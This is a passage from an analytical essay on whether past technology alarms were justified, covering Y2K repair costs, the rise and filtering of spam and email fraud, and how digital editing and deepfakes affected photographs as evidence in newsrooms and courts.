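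Lawsuits made this worse. Jurors could easily understand the bug, and American juries had been hard on companies that knowingly accepted a small risk. Quiggin thinks this helps explain why English-speaking countries, which rely more on such lawsuits, made the biggest efforts.

Stephen Horn, who chaired the House subcommittee on Y2K, drew the opposite conclusion from private spending. He said companies with shareholders could not afford to waste hundreds of millions of dollars, and "Boards of directors would not permit it", as Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reported. But directors can fear blame as much as managers do. Brown and Campbell also expected large firms with few competitors to copy one another's spending, since they could pass on a cost they all shared. These incentives make high private spending poor evidence that the work was necessary, but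 they don't show it was unnecessary, because a frightened manager would have paid for the same repairs if the danger had been real.

### How the unprepared came through

Italy was the sceptics' favourite example. Its official Y2K committee first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. The British body Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around New Year. Neither country had any serious trouble. Quiggin concluded that European countries that had done "little or nothing" about the bug were evidently unaffected.

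Italy had done a fair amount to prepare. The research firm International Data Corporation put its spending at $2.5 billion, against $34 billion in the United States, figures that apparently cover 1999 alone. The International Y2K Cooperation Center adjusted such totals for how much each country relied on computers, using telephone lines as a rough guide. By that measure, the United States spent $195 a line and Italy $97, a ratio of two to one instead of nearly fourteen to one. Sweden spent the most per line of the 50 countries, at $318, which doesn't fit well with the idea that only English-speaking countries made a large effort.

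Bulgaria is a harder case for the defenders, because it spent $2 a line. They usually answer that poorer countries had fewer computers to go wrong. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries, but points out that the bug was supposed to be worst in old mainframes running programs from the 1970s and 1980s. By that reasoning, countries with outdated computers should have suffered most.

Repairs made elsewhere must have helped countries that prepared less. Suppliers sold the same products in many countries, and multinational companies fixed their foreign plants along with their domestic ones. The Conversation's article says that those who prepared protected those who did not. Quiggin replied that this could not be true if the danger lay in huge numbers of devices that each had to be checked. But when an engineer in Ohio tests a type of lift controller, the result is also useful to anyone using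 the same type in Naples. Late starters could concentrate on the few situations in which earlier testing had found serious risks.

He also asked why Australia had not waited and copied others, as Italy had. A country of Australia's size could probably have saved money that way. The strategy would have failed if the United States and the large suppliers had waited too.

Many organisations abroad used even cheaper methods. Some set their computers' clocks back. A computer set to 1972 has the right weekdays and leap day for 2000, and it can run for years if the wrong year on its printouts doesn't matter. *Y2K Aftermath* describes most foreign fixes as temporary clock rollbacks. Other organisations switched to manual operation over the New Year or kept extra staff on duty, and Japan planned to have 100,000 technicians on call. Because these measures were also adaptations, the results in these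 countries show that a full repair was often unnecessary, but not that the bug was harmless.

Some failures were never officially reported or made public. On the Cooperation Center's website, 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. In surveys before the rollover, more than 70% of American companies said they had already had Y2K problems, almost none of which the public had heard about. Under-reporting can hide many small faults, but not a national blackout. If companies could fix their problems before anyone outside noticed, that also supports the case for fix on failure.

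### What the work cost

Nobody knows what the world spent on Y2K. Thomas gives a range of $300 billion to $500 billion but says it is not well supported by evidence.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and Campbell | United States, 1995–2001 | About $100 billion |
| International Data Corporation | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner | United States | $150–225 billion |
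| International Y2K Cooperation Center | Private sector, worldwide | $200 billion |
| International Data Corporation | Worldwide | $320 billion |
| A Newsweek journalist | Worldwide | $500 billion |

Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. If Gartner's upper estimate is right, the United States alone spent more than the Cooperation Center attributes to all private companies worldwide combined. The Senate committee noted that there was no agreed method for estimating costs. Many organisations assumed a cost of one dollar per line of code, although the price had been falling fast.

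Estimates also differ in how they treat spending that would have happened anyway. A company that replaced its payroll system in 1998 instead of 2001 could count the full price, only the cost of buying three years early, or nothing. Much of the money came from existing computer budgets, and it often bought more than protection from the bug. For example, many companies made their first complete list of their systems. So even if the bug had been harmless, the waste would have been less than the total bill.

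The usual figure for Australia's Y2K spending is A$12 billion. Quiggin suspects this is too high, because the federal government's own programme was more thorough than most and cost A$544 million.

### Large systems

The clearest evidence that repairs were needed comes from the sceptic's career. In 1986 Anderson worked for a bank that was moving its customer accounts to an American software package with two-digit years. His boss warned that 180-day deposits would start to fail 180 days before 2000, then 90-day deposits, and finally current accounts. The directors had already approved the project and refused to change it, and the boss resigned. The bank later had to spend a fortune on the problem, because it had made thousands of modifications to the package and had to remove most of them before it could install the corrected version.

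Banks would have been reckless to wait for their systems to fail before fixing them, because the fault would have reached every customer at about the same time and the repair was likely to take far longer than a bank can stay shut. When an Australian utility company lost the ability to issue accurate bills and collect payments, it ran out of money and the state government had to rescue it. The cause was a bad replacement system, one of those that Thomas says companies installed hastily or incompetently around the deadline. The Pentagon also lost its satellite intelligence for two and a half hours because of a faulty Y2K repair, and for days afterwards it received only a trickle of data from five satellites. Both cases show how badly a large system can fail, but also that the response to the alarm caused some damage.

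It is less certain how much of the repair work depended on the alarm. The New York Stock Exchange finished its seven-year project by the end of 1996, so it must have started around 1989, long before most politicians had heard of the bug. A bank would presumably also have acted once its deposits began to fail, if not earlier. But in a British survey of May 1995, 70% of computer managers and only 15% of senior managers were fully aware of the problem, and just 8% of organisations had carried out a full audit. By 1997 most audit firms had told their clients that they would not approve accounts without proof that critical systems would work, which brought the problem to the board's attention. The alarm probably didn't tell technicians anything new, but it got them the money they needed and made them start in time.

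### Embedded chips

Predictions about chips were much worse. A typical calculation, in a 1999 Irish Times article, assumed that 5% of the about four billion chips in commercial use had the bug, or 200 million. If 99.9% of those made no difference, 200,000 remained. If people caught 90% of these in time and averted 99.9% of the disasters that the others might cause, there would still be about 20 serious accidents.

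Every step in the newspaper's calculation was a guess, and the result was only as reliable as the weakest guess. A British government campaign had reported that about 5% of embedded systems failed Y2K tests, but a failure could be as minor as printing the wrong date on a tape that nobody read. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2 to 3% of chips would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, test results had lowered the prediction to 0.001%, according to *Y2K Aftermath*. Replacing 5% with 0.001% in the newspaper's calculation reduces its estimate from 20 serious accidents to 0.004.

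This is the best evidence that forecasters overestimated the hazard itself. The figure fell by a factor of at least 2,000, mainly because engineers had checked. Repairs cannot explain the fall if the figure describes how many chips had the fault to begin with. But the rate was higher in some equipment. The food company Kraft tested 832 of the controllers that run its factory equipment. About 10% of them (83) used dates in some way, and 4% of those (about three) had faults. The overall fault rate was therefore roughly 0.4%, about 400 times the rate for chips in general.

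Kraft found only three faults in 832 controllers, but it thought testing was worthwhile because a line that might be undercooking food has to stop, and the company has to destroy any food it cannot be sure about. It had to test about 277 controllers to find each faulty one, so testing saved money if a failure cost more than 277 tests. The Senate committee had estimated the cost of recovering from a critical failure at $20,000 to $3.5 million. At the lower figure, testing would save money only if each test cost less than about $72. At the higher figure, the limit would be about $12,600.

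Much of the waste came from repeating tests that others had already done. Britain's Medical Devices Agency refused to run a general clearing house for medical equipment information, saying it could not verify the claims. Hundreds of hospitals and clinics therefore wrote separately to the same manufacturers, and Anderson complained that lawyers seemed to have written the replies. If one body had tested each common model and published the results, the forecasts might have fallen a year or two earlier.

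### Small firms

Officials worried about small businesses until the end. Route Fifty's *Government nearly ready for 2000, administration says* (1999) reported that Koskinen was still concerned in November 1999 about organisations that planned to fix problems as they occurred, and that an October survey had found only half of 2,700 emergency call centres ready. A few call centres did have problems, but small businesses reported very few.

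The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which Koskinen chaired, later suggested that small firms had not bothered to report faults they fixed quickly. Quiggin pointed out that this meant fixing faults only when they appeared had worked. Anderson had expected it to work for small firms, because they can usually go back to paper overnight. Even his own laboratory wrote only 200 to 300 cheques a month. Some small firms did depend on one machine or one large customer, and for them it made sense to check for problems in advance.

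Suppliers' patches must have protected some of these firms without their knowledge. But urging millions of them to start their own projects seems to have achieved very little.

Twenty-five years after the rollover, Quiggin wrote in *Y2K* that it was "Safe to say this issue will never be resolved". In the discussion below the article, he agreed that the repairs had been a success for programmers in big organisations whose critical systems needed correct dates. He still thought it absurd that the government body on whose board he had sat, which mainly produced reports, was told to check its microwave ovens. He and Thomas therefore disagree less than their reputations suggest. They differ mostly on how many systems were like the bank's and how many were like the microwave, and few people tried to count them while the records were fresh. The Australian government's report on the country's public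 and private Y2K work was 17 pages long and did not compare the costs with the benefits.

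## Why did spam not destroy email?

Spam grew as fast as people feared, but email providers stopped most of it before their customers saw it. They had begun filtering before the alarm peaked, because junk mail cost them money and annoyed their customers. Ordinary adaptation therefore seems to explain most of the gap between the warning and the outcome. Filtering has been expensive, though, and it has worked much better against bulk advertising than against fraud.

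### The fear in 2003

At the FTC's three-day public forum on spam in spring 2003, FTC chairman Timothy Muris said that angry consumers were forwarding about 130,000 spam messages a day to the agency, up from 10,000 a day in 2001, according to Young's *FTC Struggles To Gain Ground In War On Spam* (2003). The agency told Congress that July, in its *Prepared Statement of the Federal Trade Commission on "Unsolicited Commercial Email"* (2003), that nearly all the panelists believed email had reached a "tipping point". Unless somebody acted, they thought, people might lose so much confidence in email that spam would hinder "or even destroy" it. Orson Swindle's remark that spam was about to kill email left out the condition that this might happen only if nobody acted.

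In October 2003 the Pew Research Center concluded from its June survey that spam was "beginning to undermine the integrity of email". A quarter of email users said they used email less because of spam, and 60% of those, or 15% of all email users, said it had cut their use in a big way. Among users with personal accounts, 55% said it was sometimes hard to get to the mail they wanted to read. Many people were afraid of missing real messages. One woman, whose husband was in a medical study, worried about accidentally deleting a nurse's message about his treatment. A consultant who lost an hour a day to spam put the cost at more than $45,000 a year.

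The economics of spam gave no reason to expect it to stop. If sending a million messages costs $50 and each sale earns $25, two buyers are enough to cover the cost. In Pew's survey, 7% of email users had at some time ordered something from an unsolicited email, though not all of those messages were strictly spam. If a filter blocks 90% of the messages, the spammer can send ten million for $500 and reach as many people as before. Better filtering can therefore increase the amount of spam sent, so volume is a poor measure of harm.

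Bill Gates made the opposite mistake in January 2004, when he promised that spam would be solved in two years. A Microsoft spokesman's softer prediction that spam would be "down to a very manageable level", reported in Datamation's *Gates Predicts Death of Spam*, came closer to the truth. When the two years were up, Digital Trends' *Update on Microsoft's Spam Solution Promise* noted that spam still used huge amounts of bandwidth and storage, but that filters had arguably made it much less of a nuisance in daily life.

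CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target* reports that Gates had counted on a way to verify who sent a message, as well as the payments he favoured. Verification took much longer than two years to arrive, and the payments never did. A charge of one cent per message would have raised the cost of sending a million messages from $50 to $10,000, but it would have worked only if most of the world's email systems had adopted it together. Spammers were also starting to send through other people's hijacked computers, whose owners would have received the bill.

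### What email users reported

The Pew Research Center repeated its main questions three times, so its surveys show how alarm about spam rose and faded. It interviewed 1,380 internet users in June 2003 and another 1,421 in early 2005 for *Email users get more spam*, then 1,405 email users for *Spam 2007* (2007).

| Date of survey | Used email less because of spam | Trusted email less because of spam | Found being online unpleasant because of spam |
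|---|---|---|---|
| June 2003 | 25% | 52% | 71% |
| February 2004 | 29% | 62% | 77% |
| January–February 2005 | 22% | 53% | 67% |
| February–March 2007 | 19% | 55% | 63% |

The last figure in the final column is not quite comparable with the others, because in 2007 Pew asked about "using email" rather than "being online".

Each survey has a margin of error of about three points, so the drop from 25% in 2003 to 22% in 2005 could be chance, but the drop to 19% by 2007 probably isn't. These figures leave out anyone who had given up email altogether, but few people can have done so, because 91% of internet users were using email in both February 2003 and 2007. Trust fell sharply in early 2004 and mostly recovered within a year, but then stayed slightly below its 2003 level.

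Pew also asked people in 2003 and 2007 how spam affected their own life on the internet, and the share who called it a big problem fell from 25% to 18%. In 2005, 52% of internet users called spam a big problem in answer to a differently worded question, so that figure is not comparable with the other two.

Meanwhile, there was far more spam. The filtering company MessageLabs put it at 40% of email in 2003 and 73% in an average month of 2004. Spam per real message had therefore quadrupled in a year, from two spam messages for every three real ones to about eight. Yet when Pew asked about personal accounts in early 2005, 47% of users had noticed no change, 28% were getting more spam and 22% less. Something was removing most of the extra spam before it reached users.

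### How a filter reads a message

The filters that became popular around 2002 and 2003 used Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability from new evidence. Someone first sorted a few thousand old messages into spam and real mail, and a program counted how often each word appeared in each pile.

Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the odds that a message is spam start at 1 to 1. The word "mortgage" appears in 20% of spam and 1% of real mail. Because it is 20 times as common in spam, a message that contains it has odds of 20 to 1, or a 95% chance of being spam. If the message also contains "free", which appears in 30% of spam and 6% of real mail, the filter multiplies the odds by five, which raises them to 100 to 1, or about 99%.

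Suppose the recipient is buying a house, and a message contains "mortgage" and her lawyer's surname. The surname appears in 5% of her real mail but only 0.01% of spam, so the filter divides the 20 to 1 odds of spam by 500. That leaves odds of 1 to 25, or about a 4% chance of spam, so the filter lets the message through. Spammers can avoid suspicious words, but they can't easily guess which words mark a message as real for each person.

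Multiplying the odds this way assumes that words appear independently, but words like "mortgage" and "refinance" often occur together, so the filter's scores tend to be too close to 0% or 100%. The filter can still sort mail well if it scores most spam higher than most real messages. The provider then has to choose a cut-off. Deleting one real message usually does more harm than delivering several junk ones, so a cautious provider might divert only messages that score above 99%. In June 2003, 30% of email users were worried that filters would block mail meant for them.

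As the volume of spam grew, filters had to keep improving to stop more of it from reaching inboxes. AOL said in 2003 that it was blocking about 67 spam messages per inbox per day, or up to 80% of its incoming mail. A filter that catches 95% of 67 messages lets through three or four a day, and one that catches 99% lets through fewer than one. If the volume quadruples, the better filter has to catch 99.75% to let through the same number. Spammers tried to evade filters by misspelling words, putting text inside pictures and adding nonsense to make every copy look different. Some of the subject lines in Pew's 2003 report already contained strings of random letters.

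### Checking who sent it

Word counts work less well when a spammer can imitate ordinary mail, so providers also look at the sender. A reputation system keeps a running score for each sending computer and, in later systems, each domain, the part of an address after the @ sign. It lowers the score of a sender whose messages draw many complaints, go to addresses that nobody has ever used, or suddenly increase from ten a day to a million. If the score falls low enough, providers block the sender's mail regardless of its content.

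Large providers have an advantage against spam because they see the same sender across millions of inboxes. Reiley and Rao's 2012 working paper reports that such economies of scale helped concentrate email in the hands of a few companies. Anyone who runs a small mail server today has to persuade those companies that it is trustworthy. In 2003 Pew expected that stopping spam would make email "more regulated, more monitored, more closed-door", and this part of its forecast has held up well.

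Reputation is of little use if senders can lie about who they are. Email's original design let anyone put any address in the "from" line, and panelists at the FTC forum estimated that 50% to 90% of email was untraceable. Engineers closed the gap with three standards that build on one another:

- With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of a domain publishes a list of the computers allowed to send its mail. The receiving provider checks whether the message came from one of them. Forwarded mail often fails, because it arrives from a computer that isn't on the list.
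- With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sender's computer adds a digital signature to each message, using a secret key. The receiving provider checks it against a public key that the domain's owner has published. A valid signature shows which domain signed the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since.
- A message can pass both checks for one domain while showing the reader another. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) requires the domain that passed to match the one in the visible "from" line. The owner also publishes an instruction to deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail.

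Authentication doesn't show that a sender is honest. A criminal can register a domain that looks like a bank's and authenticate it correctly. But if the criminal then sends a million messages from it, that domain gets the bad reputation rather than the bank.

DKIM and DMARC matter today, but they can't explain why email users were happier by January 2005, because DKIM became a standard in 2007 and a group of large companies launched DMARC in 2012. The recovery that Pew measured must have come mostly from filtering and from blocking known bad senders.

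In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to use the authentication standards. Anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts must now use all three, let people leave marketing lists with one click, and keep complaints below 0.3%, or 15 per 5,000 delivered messages. Content filters followed soon after the alarm about spam, but a general requirement that bulk senders prove who they are took more than 20 years.

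### Cutting off computers and payments

Some defenders attacked the spam business itself. By the late 2000s most spam came from botnets, networks of home and office computers that criminals controlled without the owners' knowledge. McColo, a Californian hosting company, housed many of the servers used to control the botnets. When its internet suppliers disconnected it in November 2008, worldwide spam fell by more than half almost at once. But within months the operators had moved elsewhere and the volume had largely recovered.

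Payments were a better target, because a bank was much harder for spammers to replace than a computer. Kirill Levchenko and other computer scientists placed test orders for pills, fake watches and software with the shops that spammers advertised. In 2011 they reported that a few banks processed the payments for 95% of the spam-advertised goods they studied. A brand owner or card network could therefore cut off a shop's income by persuading its bank to drop it, even while the spam was still going out.

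### Who adapted

Ordinary users did little to protect themselves from spam. Between June 2003 and January 2005, the share who avoided posting their email address on websites fell from 69% to 64%, while the share who had chosen an address that spammers would find hard to guess rose from 14% to 19%. About as many people bought from spam as before, and Pew thought that was enough to keep it profitable.

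By 2007, email users showed more signs of learning. The share who had clicked on a link in spam for more information had fallen from 33% in 2003 to 23%, and the share who had bought something had fallen from 7% to 4%. But the main change in users' behaviour was to accept protection built by others. Of email users, 71% said they relied on filters from their provider or employer, while 41% applied their own.

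Email providers had strong reasons to build spam filters. They paid to carry and store spam, and a customer with a full inbox could move to a competitor. In April 2003, just before the FTC forum opened, AOL, Microsoft and Yahoo agreed to share information about spam. Employers had a motive too, since they were paying staff to delete it. In June 2003, 62% of people with work accounts said their employer filtered spam, and half of those received none at work.

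This is stronger evidence of ordinary adaptation than exists for most alarms, because the providers counted what they blocked. But those counts would overstate how bad an unfiltered inbox would have been, since spammers sent so many messages partly because filters stopped most of them. Still, mail that was up to 80% junk would have been hard to use, and the panelists who called for action were probably right that email needed it.

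### What the law added

The CAN-SPAM Act, the main American law against spam, took effect on 1 January 2004. It banned false sender information and misleading subject lines, and it required commercial senders to offer a working way to opt out. But it allowed companies to email strangers until they objected, and it overrode most state laws that were stricter.

The FTC had told Congress six months earlier that legal measures alone would not solve the problem. Finding a spammer was slow and expensive. The agency had also brought 54 cases involving spam without a specific spam law, mostly over deceptive messages, so the Act added to powers it already had.

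The Act's early results were poor. Users' complaints were worse in February 2004 than before it passed, and MessageLabs's figures show that spam became much more common that year. It is hard to argue that the Act kept spam under control when spam grew so quickly afterwards, although it might have grown even faster without the Act.

The CAN-SPAM Act may have had more success against pornographic spam. The share of email users who said they had received any fell from 71% in February 2004 to 63% a year later and 52% in 2007. Under the Act, the FTC required senders to label such messages in the subject line from May 2004, which made labelled messages easy to filter and senders who omitted the label easier to prosecute. But users hated pornographic spam most, so providers would have worked hard to block it even without the Act.

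The Act probably helped indirectly by giving honest companies common rules. Once real businesses used their own names and offered a way to unsubscribe, mail that did neither looked more suspicious. Public alarm may also have helped competitors cooperate. The FTC held a summit on email authentication in November 2004, when companies were still promoting rival systems. These are the clearest signs that the warnings led to prevention, and they look small compared with what providers did for their own reasons. The 2024 rules include a requirement very like the Act's opt-out rule, but with a penalty that works across borders, since Gmail can refuse mail from anywhere.

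### The cost of keeping email usable

Email survived, but spam still costs money. Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that it cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, or roughly $60 per person. Other authors often put the cost at $50 billion, and in 2003 Pew collected guesses for American business alone that ranged from $10 billion to $87 billion.

The estimate mainly combines the time people lose to spam that gets past the filters with the cost of the technology, as Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012) explains. Rao and Reiley note that the total would have been much higher without private spending on anti-spam systems. A forecaster who counts only the spam people see would miss part of the harm, because spammers also impose the cost of protection on everyone else.

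Spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide, and Americans alone lost about $100 for every dollar of that revenue. Digitopoly's discussion puts the benefit to spammers higher, at around $300 million, which would lower the ratio to about 67 to 1. In their working paper, Reiley and Rao calculated that car theft, a notoriously wasteful crime, does about a third as much damage as spam for each dollar the criminal gains.

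A ratio like this explains why spam can persist even though nearly everyone wants it gone. Senders need very little income to keep going, and the people who bear the $20 billion cost have no simple way to pay them to stop.

### From advertising to fraud

As filters made bulk advertising less profitable, criminals had more reason to send messages that could earn a lot from one reply. In phishing, the sender pretends to be a bank or another trusted body to obtain passwords or account details. When Pew first asked about phishing, in January 2005, 35% of email users had received such a message, and 2% of those said they had given the information. That is 0.7% of email users, or about 800,000 people based on Pew's 2003 count of 117 million adult users. The share who had received phishing messages was still 36% in 2007, although pornographic spam had declined.

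The newest figures show that the volume of spam is now a poor guide to losses. Kaspersky estimated that 45% of email was spam in 2025, well below MessageLabs's 73% for 2004, although the two companies watched different mail. Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025* reports that the company's software blocked 554 million attempts to open phishing links that year. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counted 191,561 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center about phishing and related impersonation, with losses of $216 million.

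Losses were far larger from business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier, often from a hijacked account, and asks an employee to send money. The FBI received 24,768 complaints about it in 2025, with losses totalling $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. The total is about 15 times what Rao and Reiley estimated the spam trade earned worldwide in a year, before adjusting for inflation. A filter that looks for a million similar messages is unlikely to catch a single polite request, which AI can now help to write, and a message from a hijacked account passes every authentication check.

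Fraud has also spread to channels where email's defences don't apply. In 2024 email was still the most common way for scammers to reach people who reported fraud to the FTC, ahead of phone calls and texts. In 2025 texts became the most common, with 411,424 reports and a median loss of $1,000, against 361,081 reports and a median loss of $415 for email, according to Experian's *U.S. Fraud and Identity Theft Losses Topped $15.8 Billion In 2025*. Scams that began on social media caused the largest total losses. The FTC found that people reported losing far more to scams that began on Facebook alone than to either text or email scams.

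Some of this is probably displacement, since a criminal whose emails go to the junk folder has good reason to try texting instead. But the reports can't show how much. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* puts losses from all fraud reported to the FTC that year at nearly 430% more than in 2020. Fraud on that scale can't consist only of old email scams moved to other channels. Investment scams made up about half of the losses, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*, and many of those depend on weeks of friendly conversation, which social media and messaging apps would have made easier even without email filters.

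## Did digital editing end the photograph's use as evidence?

Digital editing didn't end the use of photographs as evidence. Judges still admit them and newspapers still print them. The main reason is that courts and newspapers had been checking where photographs came from since long before computers, much as email providers dealt with forged messages partly by checking who had sent them. But these checks take time, and people do them most carefully when they could lose a job or a lawsuit. AI programs can now produce convincing fakes in seconds, and some of the worst fakes do harm even when nobody believes them.

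### What the warnings predicted

The alarm grew out of *National Geographic*'s February 1982 cover. The magazine's staff had moved a pyramid in the photograph to turn a horizontal picture into a vertical one. The change might have gone unnoticed if the photographer, Gordon Gahan, had not complained, according to Museum of Hoaxes' *The Case of the Moving Pyramids*. The editor-in-chief still defended the cover in a letter that Brand and colleagues printed in their 1985 article. He argued that the photographer could have got much the same picture by standing slightly to one side.

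Loren Carpenter, the Lucasfilm engineer, held a view similar to that of the article's imaginary lawyer, who wanted photographs out of every courtroom. He told Kevin Kelly that "You can throw out photographs as evidence". Kelly expected magazines to advertise "unaltered" pictures the way grocers sell organic apple juice, to readers who could not check the claim. Jay Kinney, the third author, feared that people might grow too tired to separate real pictures from fakes, which would give the advantage to whoever had the most powerful transmitters.

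George Wedding, director of photography at The Sacramento Bee, gave the clearest timeframe. He told Lasica (1989), in *Photographs that lie*, that the photograph "as a record of fact, may no longer exist in three or four years", or by about 1993.

Fred Ritchin, a former picture editor, argued in *In Our Own Image* (1990) that people would use software to remake the world to their liking, and would rely on the myth that the camera never lies to pass the results off as photographs. In an undated quotation in PhotoQuotations' *Fred Ritchin*, he warns that there "may eventually" be "a profound undermining of photography's status as an inherently truthful pictorial form".

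Mitchell (1994) set out the theoretical argument in *Intention and Artifice*, a chapter of a book first published in 1992. A photograph records light from an object, so nobody can photograph an angel, though a painter can paint one. Once anyone could alter an image at any stage, he argued, that link between picture and object no longer held: "The referent has come unstuck". Experts could examine a film negative for tampering, but a computer file kept no such evidence. He still thought a digital picture deserved at least as much trust as an unretouched print if a camera had recorded it automatically, the file was an exact copy and the software displayed it correctly. These conditions were difficult to prove.

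In June 1994 *Time* and *Newsweek* put the same police photograph on their covers. It showed O. J. Simpson, a former football star charged with murdering his ex-wife and her friend. The Seattle Times' *Time Magazine Draws Fire For `Manipulated' O.J. Cover* (1994) reported that *Time* had darkened his skin and blurred the contours of his face. Critics called the result racist. "I have never been so wrong about how one would be received", the managing editor wrote in Time's *To Our Readers* (1994). He had regarded the cover as an artist's portrait, not a news photograph. Anyone at a newsstand could see the alteration without an expert's help by comparing the two magazines.

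### Faking before computers

Photographers were combining negatives in the 1840s. Early materials could not capture a landscape without overexposing the sky, so many photographers added a sky from another negative, and some used the same sky in several pictures. *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) draws on historians' work to show that much of the later alarm about photo manipulation was not new either. In the 1860s William Mumler sold portraits that used multiple exposures to show the ghosts of dead relatives beside the sitter. After his trial in 1869, the New York World asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?"

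Some fakes were political. After the fall of the Paris Commune in 1871, Eugène Appert photographed actors in staged atrocities, replaced their heads with those of Communards, and sold the prints with dates and lists of names. In the 1930s a historian still took them for unaltered photographs of staged events. Newspapers tolerated fakes too, and the editor of a photography magazine wrote in 1898 that "everybody 'fakes'".

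Newspapers became more reliable without any change in the camera. In the 1880s reporters often invented details to add colour, and "fake" was a neutral word for doing so. By the late 1890s they presented themselves as professionals who dealt in facts, and "fake" had become an insult. News photographers then used the word against colleagues who altered pictures. Faked pictures still appeared in the 1920s, but by then a respectable news photographer could not admit to making them.

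### Does trust rest on pictures or on people?

Habgood-Coote uses this history to answer the philosopher Regina Rini, who gave what he considers the clearest account of the threat from deepfakes, realistic videos made with machine learning. Rini argued that watching a video is like seeing an event for oneself, because the viewer does not have to trust anyone, so people can use recordings to check what others say. But once anyone can fake a video, she argued, viewers have to trust whoever made it, just as they would have to trust someone describing the event.

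Habgood-Coote replies that viewers always depended on other people. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on those who designed, built and maintained it. Someone who believes a news photograph relies on photographers and editors who follow rules, and on colleagues who punish those who don't. Deepfakes break those rules and make recordings less reliable, but Appert's montages did the same. If widespread faking made all recordings worthless, most 19th-century photographs would be worthless too.

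The philosopher Don Fallis agrees that the change is one of degree, but in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) he still considers it a serious threat. An example shows how a change of degree can be serious. Suppose an editor puts the odds that an event happened at 1 to 10. If it happened, there is a 20% chance that the editor will receive a picture of it, and if it did not, there is a 0.1% chance that the editor will receive a fake. A picture is then 200 times as likely if the event happened, so receiving one raises the odds to 20 to 1, or a probability of about 95%. If cheap software raises the chance of a fake to 2%, the same picture raises the odds only to 1 to 1, or 50%. If the editor accepts pictures only from known photographers, the chance of a fake may fall back to 0.1%.

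In 2022, when a convincing deepfake required a large set of images, technical knowledge and a powerful computer, Habgood-Coote called most deepfakes "superbly janky". Those limits are no longer reassuring. In 1985, Brand and his colleagues needed about six hours and a machine costing over $1 million to put flying saucers over San Francisco. By August 2024, a phone could do similar work in a few seconds, as MacRumors' *Google's Pixel AI Image Creation and Editing Tools Are Kind of Terrifying* (2024) described. Indicator's *Google reimagines deceptive photo editing* anticipated the objection that people had panicked about Photoshop too, and argued that the new tool made faking much simpler.

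Speed matters most where nobody has a reputation to protect. A customer who fakes a photograph of rotten fruit risks little more than a refused refund, whereas a news photographer may lose a career. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) cites reports of customers who allegedly faked such photographs with AI, while the shopping platforms said they could not tell whether the pictures were fake.

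Investigating every refund claim may not be worth the cost. Suppose each refund is $20 and a check that always finds the fakes costs $5. If one claim in 100 is fake, the shop would spend $500 checking 100 claims to save $20. Checking every claim pays only if more than a quarter of them are fake. Habgood-Coote's argument is therefore convincing for courts and newspapers, which can afford to ask questions, but much less so for refunds or social media. In Justice Everywhere's *The First Week I Fell for Political Deepfakes Twice*, a specialist in how people gain knowledge from others admitted believing two AI-made images that had appeared in social media feeds in December 2025.

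### Newsroom rules

When the Associated Press moved to digital pictures in 1990, its photo editor told staff that the content of a photograph "will NEVER be changed or manipulated in any way". The memo, reprinted in Nieman Reports, allowed cropping and the usual darkroom adjustments to light and dark, and said the answers to the new questions "all come from old values". According to Lasica, most newspapers had already banned retouching by 1989 and treated faking as grounds for dismissal.

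The warnings had some effect. *National Geographic* gave up its defence of the pyramids cover after a public outcry, and by 1989 its associate art director was promising never again to shift "any one of the Seven Wonders of the World". Stewart Brand had predicted this response within a year, and he was right except perhaps about the timing. According to *How We Spot Altered Pictures* (Goldberg, 2016), the magazine now also asks photographers for raw files, the unprocessed data from the camera's sensor.

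A scandal in 2006 tested these rules. During the war in Lebanon, Reuters published a picture by Adnan Hajj, a freelance photographer, who had copied patches of smoke to make an air strike on Beirut look worse. After bloggers noticed the repeated patches, Reuters withdrew the picture, found another that he had altered, stopped using him and removed all 920 of his photographs from its archive. The editors had missed a clumsy fake, but every other freelancer could see how severely Reuters punished it.

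Compliance is still far from complete. World Press Photo disqualified 22 entrants from its 2015 contest for manipulation, according to Nightingale, Wade and Watson's *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* (2017). They also cite a survey in which a quarter of photojournalists admitted altering the content of their pictures at least sometimes.

### What a court needs

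In American federal courts, the side offering a photograph needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. The imaginary lawyer of 1985 was wrong to think that side must rule out forgery. Usually a witness, who need not be the photographer, confirms that the picture shows the scene fairly and accurately. If nobody saw the event, as often happens with security cameras, a lawyer can show how the system recorded the footage and who has held it since (the chain of custody).

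An honest witness can still be wrong. Nightingale and colleagues mention experiments in which people who looked at doctored photographs came to remember events that never happened, such as a childhood balloon ride. Witnesses can also lie. In one of the first documented cases of its kind, a Californian court rejected an AI-made video that supposedly showed a real witness, penalised the side that submitted it, and dismissed the lawsuit in September 2025.

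Lawmakers have changed little so far. In 2025 the committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence decided to keep a rule on deepfakes in reserve instead of publishing it. Under the draft, anyone who objected to a picture would first need some evidence of fabrication, since the mere possibility of a fake would still not be enough. The other side would then have to show that the picture was probably genuine. Since August 2025 Louisiana has required lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before offering it.

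The early warnings therefore seem to have been wrong about the courts mostly because they overestimated the hazard. Courts already had a way to handle pictures that might be false, and newspapers already punished fakers. The alarm probably hastened some newsroom rules, but it did little to keep photographs in court, because judges went on relying on witnesses as before.

### Spotting fakes

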